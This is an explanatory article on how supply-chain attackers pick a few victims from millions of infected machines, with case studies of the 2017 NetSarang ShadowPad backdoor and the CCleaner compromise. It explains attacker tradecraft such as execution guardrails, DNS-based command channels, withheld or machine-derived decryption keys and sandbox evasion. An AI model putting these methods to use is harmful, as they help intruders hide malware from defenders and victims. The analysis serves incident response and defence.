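# Selective second-stage targeting in mass supply-chain compromises

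## How a staged attack picks its victims

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through software or a service they already trust. Typically, the attackers break into a software company and hide malicious code in one of its products, which the company's customers then install. A popular product may have millions of users, most of whom have nothing a spy would want, so some attackers use the mass infection only to gain access and then target a handful of the infected machines. In 2017, attackers tampered with CCleaner, a clean-up program for home computers. Avast, the antivirus company that owned the program's developer, reported in *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* that 1,646,536 computers contacted the attackers' server and 40 of them, about one in 41,000, received the more capable malware that followed.

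Attackers can separate 40 machines from more than a million and a half at several points in an attack. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, mentions two broad patterns. Some attackers limit the malicious software to the victims they want, while others distribute it widely and follow up on only a few. The point at which they choose their victims affects how much they must know beforehand and how much an investigator can learn from a machine they passed over.

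### Updates and code signing

Most programs now update themselves. The copy on each customer's machine regularly checks the vendor's servers for a new version, then downloads and installs it, often without any action by the user. CISA's *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, gives two reasons why this exposes customers. Many products run with elevated privileges (permission to change almost anything on the machine). They also communicate often with the vendor's network, which gives an attacker inside that network an ongoing route past the customer's firewall.

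The usual protection is code signing, in which a cryptographic signature shows that a program was signed with its publisher's key and has not been altered since. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) divides the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier. The developer writes and builds the program. The signer holds a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public, and uses the private key to compute a signature from the finished file. A certification authority, an outside body that confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate tying the signer to the public key. The verifier, often part of the customer's operating system, uses the public key to check the signature against the file. The check fails if even one byte of the file has changed since signing.

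A valid signature therefore shows who controlled the code when it was signed and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the code was clean when it reached the signer. Programmers write source code, a build server turns it into a runnable program, and the signer then signs that program. Attackers who insert malicious code into the source code or on the build server get the publisher to sign it. The malicious code then arrives signed, through the trusted channel and with the privileges of the legitimate program, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes. Stealing the private key has much the same effect, and Cooper and colleagues list both that theft and the signing of malicious code among the threats to a signing system.

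An attacker who controls only the download server has a harder task, because files are signed before they reach it. An altered file will fail the signature check if the updater performs it properly, but not every updater does.

Signing has another gap, which matters more for selective attacks. The check covers one file on one machine and doesn't compare it with what other customers received. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) uses the term "targeted backdoors" for attacks in which someone correctly signs a manipulated version. A customer who gets such a version cannot tell from the signature that everyone else got a different one.

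### Stages, command servers and profiling

The malicious component that arrives with the trusted software, called the first stage, is usually small. It either determines whether the attack goes further or reports to someone who will decide. The reports go to a command server, the attackers' machine, which returns instructions or further malware. Avast's *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* describes a first stage that collected the computer's name and lists of its installed and running programs, and could download a file.

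The second stage is the more capable malware, which the attackers deliver only to machines they have chosen. According to CISA's guide, such follow-on malware may be used to steal data or money, monitor people, disable systems, or even cause physical harm. Activation means delivering or unlocking the second stage on a particular machine. Withholding it from other machines keeps the valuable tools away from most of the people who might discover them.

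Before choosing victims, attackers profile machines by collecting facts that help them judge each one's value. One collector that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, analysed sent back the machine's MAC address, name, network domain, running processes, installed software and language setting. The MAC address is the 48-bit identifier of a network adapter, and is normally unique to it. The network domain is the name under which an organisation groups its computers, and it often reveals the user's employer. The list of installed software can reveal nearly as much about the user's job. None of this is secret in the usual sense, and ordinary support tools collect much of it too.

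### Four places to choose

Brandvold Optics, an invented company, makes lenses for chip factories. An engineer in its design office uses a laptop named DESIGN-07, which belongs to the company's network domain. In the office, the laptop goes online through a public IP address shared by all staff. The engineer has installed a free screenshot tool with several million users worldwide. A group that wants Brandvold's lens drawings has broken into the small firm that makes the tool.

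The group can choose its victims at delivery, before the server sends anything malicious. When the screenshot tool checks for an update, the request arrives from Brandvold's IP address. The request may also identify the software, its version and the operating system, and MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* (2019) notes that attackers filter on such information too. If the group controls the update server, or can divert traffic on its way there, it compares the address with a target list, which holds identifiers for the machines it wants. It then sends the tampered file to Brandvold and the genuine one to everyone else. After an intrusion on one of its servers, the web-hosting company Hostinger said the intruders could have redirected some of a program's update requests to their own servers, which would have supplied a compromised download.

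To choose victims when they request the update, the attackers must know in advance something visible in the request, usually the company's public IP addresses. They can't use these addresses to tell the design office from the canteen, and if the engineer updates from home that evening, DESIGN-07 gets the clean file. Of the four places where selection can happen, this one is the hardest for defenders because a machine that wasn't chosen shows no trace of the attack. Its copy of the program is genuine, so examining it more closely won't help.

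The group could instead send the tampered update to all the users and put the target list inside the first stage. On DESIGN-07, the first stage reads the MAC address, finds it on the list and fetches the second stage from the command server. On any other machine, it finds no match and goes no further. MITRE calls such a test an execution guardrail and distinguishes it from checking for a sandbox, an isolated machine on which analysts run suspicious files. Malware that evades sandboxes runs unless it detects one, whereas malware with a guardrail proceeds only if it identifies its target. An analyst's test machine therefore fails the guardrail test because it isn't DESIGN-07.

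Attackers need a good deal of prior knowledge to build a list of this kind. MAC addresses do not normally travel beyond the local network, so the group would have to get the laptop's address before building the file, perhaps from an earlier break-in or a supplier's records. CERT-EU's *Operation ShadowHammer* (2019), an advisory from the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, inferred from one such list that the attackers either knew their targets beforehand or developed the list quickly as they went. Machines that are not on the list still receive the malicious code, but it does almost nothing there. Kaspersky found that in the same attack the code ran silently on these machines, apart from writing a small file of dates, which made it almost impossible to notice. However, the list is included in every copy of the code, so anyone who obtains a copy and recognises the list can try to work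 out whom the attackers were after.

If victims are selected on the command server, the first stage doesn't need to carry a list of targets. It profiles DESIGN-07 and every other machine that has the tool, then sends the results to the server, which compares them with the attackers' criteria. Talos, the threat-research group of the network-equipment maker Cisco, examined files from one such server and found that it checked each machine against lists of domains, IP addresses and machine names. The laptop receives the second stage because Brandvold's domain is on the domain list, while a student's computer in Lyon receives nothing because it doesn't match the criteria.

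The attackers need to know very little beforehand. A company's domain name is enough to begin with, and even that can come later, because the incoming reports list everyone who has installed the tool. Even if the group had never thought of Brandvold, the company's name would appear in the database once one of its machines reported in. Judging by Avast's logs, real attackers seem to have worked this way, choosing targets partly by looking at which machines they had reached, and Talos points out that the operators could add or remove domains whenever they liked. A machine that isn't chosen shows more evidence of the attack than it would if the target list were built into the tool, because it contains the first stage and contacts an unfamiliar server, which a network administrator may notice. The attackers keep both the target list and the second stage, so an analyst who has only the student's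 computer can establish that the screenshot tool reports to an unfamiliar server and can download more, but not what it would have downloaded or who was meant to get it.

Finally, the operators can send the later malware to everybody in encrypted form and withhold the key. Every copy of the screenshot tool then contains the same encrypted malware. DESIGN-07 sends its name and domain, an operator takes an interest, and the server sends back the key. Kaspersky's *Popular server management software hit in supply chain attack* describes a backdoor, a hidden means of remote control, that worked this way. Until its operators activated it, it sent only the computer, domain and user names, once every eight hours. Trend Micro's *ShadowPad Backdoor Found in Server Management Software* adds that the attackers activated it only if they found this data interesting.

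As with selection at the command server, the attackers can choose their targets after infected machines report in, so they don't need a target list when they release the update. They do need a finished payload, because it ships with the first stage. A machine they don't choose shows brief, regular traffic and a block of data that nobody can read without the key. The encryption hinders the investigator, but an encrypted payload is still more useful than none, because it can be studied and, if the attackers used the same key for every copy, one captured key would decrypt them all.

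Environmental keying, which is easily confused with withholding a key, encrypts a payload with a key derived from the target machine, so that no other machine can decrypt it. The group might compute a key from the laptop's domain and disk serial number. DESIGN-07 would then derive the right key by itself, while the student's computer would derive a wrong one. MITRE's *Execution Guardrails* explains that this method is attractive because the key is neither included in the payload nor sent over a network that someone may be monitoring. But the attackers must know the laptop's exact values before they encrypt anything. In that respect the method resembles putting a target list in the first stage, except that there is no list for an analyst to read.

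Attackers can also combine these arrangements. In the attack with the built-in list, Kaspersky found that a machine on the list sent the matching entry to the command server when it requested the next stage. The operators therefore knew which entry had matched before they supplied the next stage, and could in principle still withhold it.

### Choosing a product is not choosing a machine

An older and simpler way to aim a supply-chain compromise is to tamper with a product whose users are of interest. CISA cites attackers who spread malware in 2017 through tax accounting software popular in Ukraine. ODNI's *Software Supply Chain Attacks*, a summary from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists a 2020 case that involved Chinese tax software. Choosing the product narrows the set of possible victims before any code runs. To make that choice, the attackers only need to know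 who buys which products, so they can do it without a target list, profiling or a command server.

Choosing a product to compromise selects a population but doesn't distinguish between the people in it. Second-stage targeting is selective if two customers who installed the same product, or requested the same update, could fare differently because of who they were. If the laptop at Brandvold received the second stage and the student's computer in Lyon did not, the attackers selected machines. If both received it, the attackers selected at most a product, and may have just used whichever software company they could break into.

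Attackers can choose a product for the kind of users it has and then choose individual victims among them. If the group had compromised a tool used mainly by system administrators, it would have started with a smaller and more valuable set of machines, because administrators hold the passwords to other systems. It could still have picked out Brandvold from that set. The compromise of a specialised product is therefore weak evidence that the attackers chose individual victims, and the compromise of a mass-market product doesn't count against this.

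## NetSarang, 2017: a backdoor that waited for a key from its operators

NetSarang, a company with headquarters in South Korea and the United States, makes software that system administrators use to manage remote servers. The versions it released on 18 July 2017 contained a backdoor now known as ShadowPad. Every customer who installed them received the backdoor's encrypted payload, and the operators kept the key. Kaspersky called this one of the largest known supply-chain attacks in its press release *ShadowPad* (2017), but could confirm only one company where the operators had activated the payload.

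The attackers hid their code in a library, a file of shared code that NetSarang's products use for network communication. Kaspersky dated the malicious version to 13 July and found the March version clean. The altered library carried a valid NetSarang signature and was in all the affected packages, so Kaspersky suspected that the attackers had changed either the source code or the files on the build servers. NetSarang had not explained the cause by September, according to 360CERT's *XShellGhost 事件技术回顾报告* (2017), a review by the emergency response team of the Chinese security company 360. The company told SC Media that it was abandoning its network and would wipe and examine each device before admitting it to a new one. Such an expensive precaution suggests that NetSarang was unsure how far the intruders had got.

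### How the key reached a machine

The backdoor sent its reports through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory for turning names into numerical addresses. A DNS query normally ends up at a server that answers for the domain being looked up. Attackers who control that server can read any text a program has placed in front of the domain name and put their own text in the answer, and a firewall treats the exchange as an ordinary lookup.

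360CERT and 360 Threat Intelligence Center's *远程终端管理工具 Xshell 被植入后门代码事件通告* (2017), a notice from another team at the same company, reconstructed what happened on a machine running Xshell, NetSarang's program for remote logins:

1. When the user starts Xshell, it loads the library. Code in the library decrypts a small module in memory and runs it. This module is the first stage.

2. The module looks for a stored key in the Windows registry, the system's database of settings. It computes the name of the registry entry from the disk's serial number, so the name differs from machine to machine.

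3. If it finds no key, it computes a domain name from the current year and month. It collects the network settings and the computer, domain and user names, encodes them as letters and puts them in front of the domain name. It then sends this as a DNS query to four public DNS servers and to whichever one the machine normally uses.

4. If the operators choose the machine, their server's answer contains the key. The module saves it in the registry and uses it to decrypt the next layer, which has been in the library since installation.

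5. That layer loads five more modules. One of them starts a standard Windows process and injects the backdoor into it. Another contacts a second command server, sends a fuller description of the machine and waits for instructions.

The first stage repeated its report every eight hours until it received an answer. According to Kaspersky, the backdoor, once activated, let the operators upload files, start programs and run any further code they sent. It stored its data encrypted in a location that differed on each victim's machine, so defenders couldn't find it by searching every computer for the same folder.

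The domain changed every month, so blocking August's domain did not block September's. The operators had already registered the domains for July to December 2017, so they apparently expected the operation to last for some time. But once analysts had extracted the domain calculation from the code, they could predict the later domains, and 360 Threat Intelligence Center published them up to July 2018.

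### The discovery and the single confirmed activation

The regular lookups led to the attack's discovery. In July 2017, security staff at a financial institution noticed suspicious DNS requests from systems that processed financial transactions and contacted Kaspersky, the institution's partner. Kaspersky traced the requests to NetSarang's software and found that the vendor had never intended the program to make them. NetSarang published clean versions on 5 August and a security notice two days later.

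Kaspersky did not name the financial institution that raised the alarm. CyberScoop's *Bad backdoor found in server software used by financial institutions* places it in Hong Kong and treats it as the company where the operators had activated the backdoor. Kaspersky's account mentions a company in Hong Kong with an activated payload but doesn't connect it to the institution. If they were different companies, the alarm may well have come from a machine the operators had passed over. In either case, every infected machine, chosen or not, tried to send the kind of reports that aroused suspicion.

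NetSarang's first statements to its customers were more reassuring than the evidence justified. On 9 August a user named Brandon (2017), in *nssock2.dll symantec antivirus*, asked on the company's support forum why his antivirus program had quarantined the library. The support team replied that the warning was genuine, but that saved login details were unaffected and there was no evidence anyone had used the backdoor. On 14 August Hongya (2017) raised the same worry in *would the saved password be stolen?*, and this time the team said that an active backdoor could have exposed server details and passwords, though the company still saw no sign of one. The next day, Kaspersky reported that the backdoor had been activated in Hong Kong.

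An administrator's copy of Xshell may hold the login details for many servers, so activating the backdoor on one laptop could open up a large part of a company's network. *Software Compromised with Backdoor Trojan*, from Canada's government response centre, CCIRC, recommended that organisations disconnect and examine every machine with a compromised version, even if they had no sign of activation.

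Estimates of how many machines installed the backdoor are rough. 360 Threat Intelligence Center put the number of affected users or machines in China alone at around 100,000, including many at well-known internet companies. It based this on lookups of the attackers' domains, which reached 8 million for August's domain and peaked on 3 August. The lookups far outnumber the machines, because a computer that ran Xshell around the clock would have sent three reports a day in five copies each, producing about 15 lookups. Trend Micro, whose figures come from its own customers' machines, recorded most of its ShadowPad detections between 16 August and 25 September in Asia-Pacific.

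The figures of one activation and 100,000 infections do not give a reliable activation rate, because they come from different observers and measure different things. Kaspersky could confirm only what it had been able to examine, so the number of activations is a minimum. It also warned that the module might be lying dormant on many other systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2017-20203*, a later record in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, still mentions only one instance of exploitation.

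A low count also does not prove that the operators were selective, because the compromised versions were available for less than three weeks and the operators may not have got round to other victims. The backdoor's design is better evidence of selection. Its first stage reported who owned each machine and did nothing more until someone replied, which would have been a pointless delay if the operators had meant to activate every copy. However, neither Kaspersky nor the two 360 teams described the criteria the operators used.

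### What the missing key protected

Before activation, the main part of the backdoor was a block of encrypted data inside a signed file. A security product that compared the block with known malware would have found no match. An analyst who ran the program on a test machine would have seen it send reports, but the operators could check the machine's name and domain and withhold the key.

Researchers soon got past the encryption. When Kaspersky went public on 15 August, it could already describe what the backdoor did after activation, and by early September both 360 teams had published the key and described all five modules. Kaspersky may have learned the key from the activated machine in Hong Kong, but Alibaba Cloud's *Xshell Advanced Backdoor Complete Analysis report (ZT)*, an unsigned, machine-translated repost of a Chinese analysis, describes an easier way to get it. Its author noticed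 that the locked layer used the same decryption algorithm as the first stage, tried the first stage's key, and found that it worked. If the account is right, every customer already had the key that the operators were withholding. The repost is weak evidence by itself, but the key it gives matches the one the 360 teams published.

Even a better key would have opened every copy of the same version once someone captured it. The backdoor saved the key in the registry of each activated machine, where an investigator could find it. The operators could therefore keep the payload secret only until someone examined one of those machines, and each activation made that more likely.

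Outsiders could also read the first stage's reports. 360 Threat Intelligence Center worked out how the first stage encoded them, wrote a decoder and used it to read some reports in publicly available traffic data. Someone who had recorded the lookups could therefore learn which machines had reported, but not how the operators had judged those machines.

Decrypting the payload did not reveal the intended victims either, because the file contained no target list. The five modules were a general-purpose platform, and 360 Threat Intelligence Center found that the installation module referred to another module that was not in the file and would have to be downloaded. Analysts who decrypted everything the customers received could tell what the operators could do on a chosen machine, but not what they wanted there.

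An attacker can build a public key into a backdoor so that it obeys only commands signed with the matching private key. This stops a rival or a researcher from taking over the infected machines, but it doesn't select victims. Whoever holds the private key can enter every machine that has the backdoor, including those of no interest to the attacker. The NetSarang backdoor did roughly the opposite. Its operators decided machine by machine whether to send the activation key, but the 360 teams' descriptions of the server's reply mention decoding and format checks and no signature. Someone else who controlled that month's domain and knew the format could apparently have activated the machines too.

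### Who was behind it, and ShadowPad's later history

Kaspersky saw similarities between ShadowPad and two older malware families, PlugX and Winnti, allegedly written by Chinese-speaking developers, but judged the similarities insufficient to establish a precise connection. Doctor Web's *Study of the ShadowPad APT backdoor and its relation to PlugX* later compared samples of ShadowPad and PlugX and found similarities in both small details of the code and its general structure. This makes a shared origin more likely, but it is much weaker evidence about who broke into NetSarang, because the people who use malware may not have written it.

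That distinction became more important as ShadowPad spread. MITRE's *ShadowPad* (2021) records that researchers at first thought APT41, a Chinese hacking group, was its only user, but have since seen various Chinese groups use it. APT41 is therefore a plausible suspect for the NetSarang attack, where the malware was first identified, but the malware alone can't prove that it was responsible. For later attacks, finding ShadowPad narrows the suspects to a set of groups. Hsieh and Chen, of the security company SentinelOne, described four separate clusters of ShadowPad activity and examined the business model behind the malware. nao_sec's *Building Casper's Shadow* (2024) calls it a widely used successor to PlugX and investigates the builder, the program attackers use to produce new copies.

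ShadowPad has appeared in other supply-chain compromises. Avast found it on computers at the developer of CCleaner, and in 2023 Trend Micro analysed a supply-chain attack on the Pakistani government that delivered ShadowPad. That sample's configuration listed four public DNS servers, three of which were also in the NetSarang version.

Attackers have also used ShadowPad without compromising a vendor, but it then needed its own way to start. The 2017 version had none, according to 360CERT, because administrators started it whenever they opened Xshell. Sophos describes a later sample that created a Windows service and a registry entry to relaunch itself.

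Reports of ShadowPad's use continued in 2025. TT Malware Log, a Japanese index of security news, lists an April article about a Chinese espionage campaign against SentinelOne and its clients. According to the headline of a November article it also lists, attackers installed ShadowPad by exploiting a flaw in WSUS, Microsoft's system for distributing Windows updates within an organisation. NetSarang's customers, by contrast, received ShadowPad in a signed software release.

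## CCleaner, 2017: forty computers chosen out of 1.6 million

Researchers who studied the NetSarang backdoor could describe the malware in detail but not how its operators assessed the machines that reported to them. The CCleaner attack, which reached customers four weeks later, is better documented because investigators obtained the attackers' command server. The server held the program that selected which machines received the second stage, a list of target companies, and a database of infected machines. Even with the server offline and its files available, Avast needed ten days and two corrections to reach a final count of the victims.

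### The break-in at Piriform

Avast bought Piriform, CCleaner's developer, on 18 July 2017. By then the attackers had been in Piriform's network for four months, according to Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform network via TeamViewer*. At 5 a.m. on 11 March, they logged in to a developer's unattended workstation through TeamViewer, a remote-control program, using a password that worked the first time. Avast could only guess that the developer had also used the password for another service, which had leaked it.

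The intruders failed twice to install malware because they lacked administrator rights, and succeeded on the third attempt. Early the next morning they moved to a second computer and planted an older version of the second-stage malware later used in the CCleaner attack. Two days later they put it on the first computer as well. After several quiet weeks, on 12 April, they installed ShadowPad, the backdoor from the NetSarang attack, on four Piriform computers. One of these was a build server, which gave them a way to alter CCleaner before Piriform signed it.

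The first malicious build dates from 2 August, and Piriform released it in version 5.33 on 15 August with a valid signature. Cisco Talos (2017) analysed the program before anyone had reported on Piriform's network, and thought an outsider had probably got into the development or build system but couldn't rule out an insider. The TeamViewer login and the malware on the build server make an outsider much more likely.

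Avast later moved Piriform's build system to its own infrastructure and replaced all the hardware. PCrisk's *Avast Reveals Second Attack Targeting CCleaner* describes a later intrusion at Avast that also targeted CCleaner.

### What the first stage reported

The attackers altered the 32-bit program in CCleaner 5.33 and one version of CCleaner Cloud. A Piriform spokeswoman told Reuters (2017) that 2.27 million users had downloaded the altered CCleaner and 5,000 had installed the altered CCleaner Cloud.

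The malicious code started before CCleaner's own code and then let the program run as usual. In the version that Talos analysed, it waited ten minutes before doing anything else, probably to outlast automated systems that watch a suspicious file for a fixed time. It then stopped if the user wasn't an administrator. On the remaining machines it collected the facts that appear in Piriform's *Security Notification for CCleaner* (2017):

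- the computer's name
- the installed software, including Windows updates
- the running processes
- the MAC addresses of the first three network adapters
- whether the program had administrator rights and whether the system was 64-bit

The attackers' database also contained each machine's network domain, which turned out to matter most for choosing victims.

The first stage encrypted this profile and sent it to a fixed IP address. It labelled the request with the name of a real Piriform website, so an administrator who noticed the traffic might well have mistaken it for normal CCleaner traffic. After contacting the server, the first stage did not contact it again for two days, or for seven days if it had run a second stage.

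If the server didn't respond, the first stage computed a fallback domain from the year and month, much as the NetSarang backdoor did. Unlike the NetSarang attackers, who had registered their domains months ahead, the CCleaner attackers had not registered theirs, so Talos did. When the main server went offline on 15 September, the infected machines began contacting the current month's fallback domain, which Talos controlled. If the attackers had registered the domains first, they could have kept access to their victims after losing the server.

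### Discovery and a mistaken all-clear

The security company Morphisec blocked malicious CCleaner installations at its customers' sites on 20 and 21 August, less than a week after the release. *Morphisec Discovers CCleaner Backdoor Saving Millions of Avast Users* (Gorelik, 2017) reports that the company investigated only after some customers shared their logs on 11 September. Morphisec alerted Avast the next day. Talos found the same code independently on 13 September, while testing a new detection tool with customers. Both companies had caught the first stage, which the attackers had given to everyone. Only one of 64 antivirus programs flagged the file when Talos published its analysis.

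When Piriform made the attack public on 18 September, it said it had not seen the second stage run and thought its activation "highly unlikely". Talos, however, told users to restore their machines to a state from before 15 August or reinstall them. A day later, Avast's chief executive and chief technology officer rejected that advice in *Update to the CCleaner 5.33.6162 Security Incident* (2017). They wrote that the second stage had never activated, so users only had to update CCleaner. CISA's *Avast's Piriform Releases Security Update for CCleaner* (2017) also encouraged users to apply the update.

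Avast relied on telemetry, the data that its security software sends back from customers' machines. About 30% of CCleaner's users ran that software, but Avast found no sign of the second stage in their data. If the attackers had picked 40 machines at random, the chance that none of them ran Avast's software would have been 0.7⁴⁰, or less than one in a million.

But the attackers chose machines by employer, and the 40 belonged to 12 companies. A large company usually uses one security product across its whole network, so Avast had closer to 12 chances than 40 of detecting the second stage. Companies such as Samsung and NEC were also probably less likely than home users to run Avast. The second stage kept part of its code in the Windows registry and ran it in memory, so Avast's software could have missed it even on a machine it was monitoring. The telemetry was therefore poor evidence that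 no users had received the second stage, though it was good evidence that few had.

On 20 September, Talos reported that the attackers' own records showed 20 machines that had received the second-stage payload. Avast confirmed this the next day and acknowledged that it was changing its earlier statement. Piriform later posted a more careful text, *Announcement*, on its customer forum, saying that it believed no home user had been harmed but had evidence that the attack targeted large technology and telecommunications companies.

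SecurityWeek's *Attack on Software Firm Was Sophisticated, Highly Targeted* noted that Talos and Avast still disagreed about how to clean an infected machine. Talos repeated its advice to restore from backups or reinstall the system, because an update replaces CCleaner but doesn't remove anything the second stage installed elsewhere. Avast still told home users to update CCleaner and run an antivirus program, and left companies to follow their own policies.

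The full records make Avast's advice to home users look reasonable, because every recorded delivery went to a company's machine. Reinstalling Windows on two million computers would have been a lot of work for almost no benefit. But on 19 September, Avast had given the same advice to everyone. If an administrator at one of the 12 companies had followed it, they would have updated CCleaner and left the second stage running.

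### How the server chose

Talos received a copy of the server's files from an "intelligence partner", according to *CCleaner Attack Targeted Telecoms, Network Hardware Providers* (Lemos, 2017). The researchers first worried that the files might be fake, but decided they were very likely genuine after checking the web server's configuration and finding their own test activity in the database.

The server checked whether each request had the form of a report from the first stage, and if not, redirected the sender to Piriform's real website. An administrator who typed the suspicious address into a browser would therefore probably have seen a harmless page.

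If the request had the right form, the server stored the machine's profile in a database table. It then checked the machine against its lists of domains, IP addresses and machine names to decide whether to send the second stage. A separate table recorded the machines that had received it.

According to published accounts of the attack, the attackers chose targets mainly by domain. One entry in the domain list could cover thousands of a company's machines, even if the attackers knew nothing about them individually. The other two lists let them choose more narrowly, down to a single named computer.

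The profiles were also useful after the attackers had chosen their targets. Talos pointed out that the attackers could use the lists of installed programs and running processes to make sure later malware would run stably and undetected on a particular machine.

### From 20 deliveries to 40

The server had been running since 31 July, and the attackers had set up its database on 11 August, but the records Talos examined covered only 12 to 16 September. In that period, more than 700,000 machines reported to the server. After removing duplicate entries, Talos counted 20 that had received the second stage.

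The older records were probably lost because the attackers had rented a cheap server and its disk filled up, judging by its logs. Avast had first suspected that someone deleted the records to cover their tracks. The database failed on 10 September. A few hours later an operator logged in and deleted logs to free space, but the database was already corrupt, and the attackers reinstalled it from scratch on 12 September. Avast took the server down with the help of law enforcement on 15 September.

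With the earlier records apparently gone, Avast estimated that the second stage had reached at least hundreds of machines. Scaling up from 20 deliveries in three and a half days gives a similar figure, about 160 over four weeks. The estimate was far too high. Before rebuilding the database, the attackers had copied the old one to a second server, which Avast found with help from US law enforcement. The copy went back to 18 August. Together, the two databases recorded 5,686,677 connections from 1,646,536 machines, of which 40 had received the second stage.

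Half of those 40 machines therefore appear in the records of the last few days. The rate of deliveries was too uneven to extrapolate, perhaps because it depended on when the operators edited the lists. Adding a large company would cause a burst of deliveries as its machines next reported in, then very few until the next edit.

Piriform's figure of 2.27 million counts users who had downloaded or installed the affected version, while 1.6 million is the number of distinct MAC addresses that had contacted the server. A computer whose user lacked administrator rights, for example, would have the malicious CCleaner but never send a report. Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017) treats the server's figure as the more accurate estimate of infections. That figure is also the better base for a selection rate, because the attackers could choose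 only among machines that had reported. Avast divided 40 by 2.27 million and got 0.0018%, but dividing by the number of machines on the server gives 0.0024%.

The records still have a gap of about 40 hours, from the evening of 10 September to the morning of 12 September, and Avast could not tell how the server behaved then. A machine that only reported to the server during the gap would probably have returned two days later and been recorded in the new database, but one that received the second stage would have stayed silent for a week, until after the server had gone offline. If the server could still deliver the second stage without a working database, any deliveries during the gap could have left no record. The figure of 40 includes only recorded deliveries, so the true number may be slightly higher.

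### The companies on the list and the companies hit

gHacks' *CCleaner Malware second payload discovered* reproduces the domain list that Talos found on the server. Its 24 entries include one that looks like a test and the domains of 18 companies, among them Samsung, Sony, Intel, Microsoft, Cisco, Vodafone, HTC and Akamai. Security Boulevard gives the machines that actually received the second stage, company by company. The two lists overlap only in part.

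| Company | Business | Machines that received the second stage | On the domain list at takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunghwa Telecom | Telecommunications, Taiwan | 13 | No |
| NEC | IT services, Japan | 10 | No |
| Samsung | Electronics | 5 | Yes |
| ASUS | Computers | 2 | No |
| Fujitsu | IT and electronics | 2 | No |
| Sony | Electronics | 2 | Yes |
| Gauselmann | Gaming and gambling, Germany | 1 | Yes |
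| InfoView2u | Video surveillance systems | 1 | Yes |
| Intel | Computer chips | 1 | Yes |
| O2 | Telecommunications, UK | 1 | Yes |
| Singtel | Telecommunications, Singapore | 1 | Yes |
| VMware | Business software | 1 | Yes |

Four of the 12 companies, with 27 of the 40 machines, are not on the seized list. They include the two with the most machines, Chunghwa Telecom and NEC. Avast concluded that the attackers had removed these two from the list after delivering the second stage. The attackers may have had what they wanted and seen no reason to expose the malware on more machines in the same network.

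Other evidence suggests that the target list changed over time. In the server's code, Avast found four more domains that the attackers had disabled, belonging to two companies it did not name. It also found that some of the 20 machines in the last few days' records belonged to domains that weren't on the list. A few of these might have been selected by IP address or machine name instead, but Talos also concluded that the operators had changed their targets while the server was active.

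The table of deliveries was much better evidence of who had been hit than the seized list, which shows only whom the attackers still wanted to target on the day they lost the server. Investigators with only the list would have warned all 18 companies on it, ten of which have no recorded delivery of the second stage, and would have missed Chunghwa Telecom and NEC, which did receive it.

The attackers probably listed some targets in advance, without knowing whether anyone there used CCleaner. Cisco was one of them, although it had not approved the program for its business systems and, as Lemos reports, found no current infections there. Keeping unapproved software off office computers may have protected the company, since being on the target list does no harm if no machine in that domain runs the first stage.

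The attackers also made at least one mistake. They listed one company's domain with the ending ".sk", which belongs to Slovakia. Avast supposed that they had meant to target the company's South Korean headquarters and had targeted its Slovak branch by accident. The only ".sk" entry on the published list is for Samsung.

Many valuable machines reported to the server but received no second-stage payload. According to SecurityWeek, Talos found 540 government systems and 51 machines with "bank" in their domain in the last few days' records. None of the 12 companies is a bank or a government body. If the attackers had wanted money or state secrets, they could have found plausible victims in their own database, so they evidently had a narrower aim.

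### Victims as a way to reach other victims

Talos thought the list suggested an attacker seeking valuable intellectual property. That motive explains the choice of chip makers and electronics companies well enough, but it is a weaker explanation for the telecommunications companies, which received 15 of the 40 deliveries.

Avast found in the server's records that the attackers had been looking for further targets among telecommunications carriers, internet providers, server-hosting companies and domain registrars. It warned that some of these could lead to more supply-chain attacks, which suggested another motive for the operation.

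Each of these businesses helps connect software vendors with their customers. A carrier or internet provider transports update requests, which an intruder in the right part of its network could divert. A hosting company runs the servers from which smaller vendors distribute their programs. A registrar keeps the records that determine where a domain name leads, and an intruder could change them to send a vendor's customers to a different server. Attackers with such access could choose their victims when the software is delivered, though they would still have to get past any signature check.

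Companies that make widely used hardware or software offer a more direct route, because an intruder may be able to tamper with the product itself, as the attackers had already done at Piriform. Their list included makers of network equipment such as Cisco, D-Link and Linksys. Two of the deliveries went to ASUS, which was the compromised vendor in another supply-chain attack the following year.

The records do not show that the attackers used any of the 40 machines in this way. Avast cautioned that a second stage on one computer doesn't mean that the attackers had compromised the company's whole network. The same foothold at a company such as Intel could also serve both to steal designs and to prepare further attacks. Neither aim explains very well why the attackers targeted Gauselmann, the gambling company.

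### A third stage that nobody recovered

The attackers hid the second stage inside altered copies of legitimate files from Corel and Symantec. Its main task was to find another command server and download more code. It could get that server's address from a GitHub profile, a WordPress page or a DNS record. None of these worked by the time Avast tried them, so the investigators could analyse the second stage but not learn what it would have downloaded.

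The best clue to the attackers' plans came from Piriform's own computers. In March 2018 Avast reported finding ShadowPad on four of them, along with preliminary versions of the first and second stages. The attackers had installed the early second stage in March 2017 and ShadowPad a month later. Avast inferred that the second stage had downloaded ShadowPad, and that the attackers intended to repeat the sequence on their chosen CCleaner users.

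The version of ShadowPad on the Piriform machines included a keylogger. The keylogger encrypted its log with an identifier from the computer's hard drive, so Avast was able to decrypt the log and found recorded keystrokes from Visual Studio, a program for writing software.

This inference is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The servers that the early second stage contacted had shut down before Avast examined the computers, so nobody could confirm that those servers had supplied ShadowPad. Avast judged that the copy at Piriform was custom-built, probably for that company, and it had no sample of a third stage from any CCleaner user. The attackers also needed prolonged control of Piriform's network to alter its product, whereas they may have wanted something else at Samsung or NEC. Avast did not know whether they meant to send a third stage to all 40 machines, to some or to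 none.

### Conflicting clues about the attackers

Most of the early evidence pointed to China. Costin Raiu, a researcher at Kaspersky, noticed that the malicious code resembled earlier tools of a Chinese hacking group known as APT17, Axiom or Group 72. Avast compared the two and found some functions almost identical, and Talos confirmed the overlap, though it said this was by no means proof. The server's scripts used China's time zone, and the target list included quite a few Asian companies but none from China.

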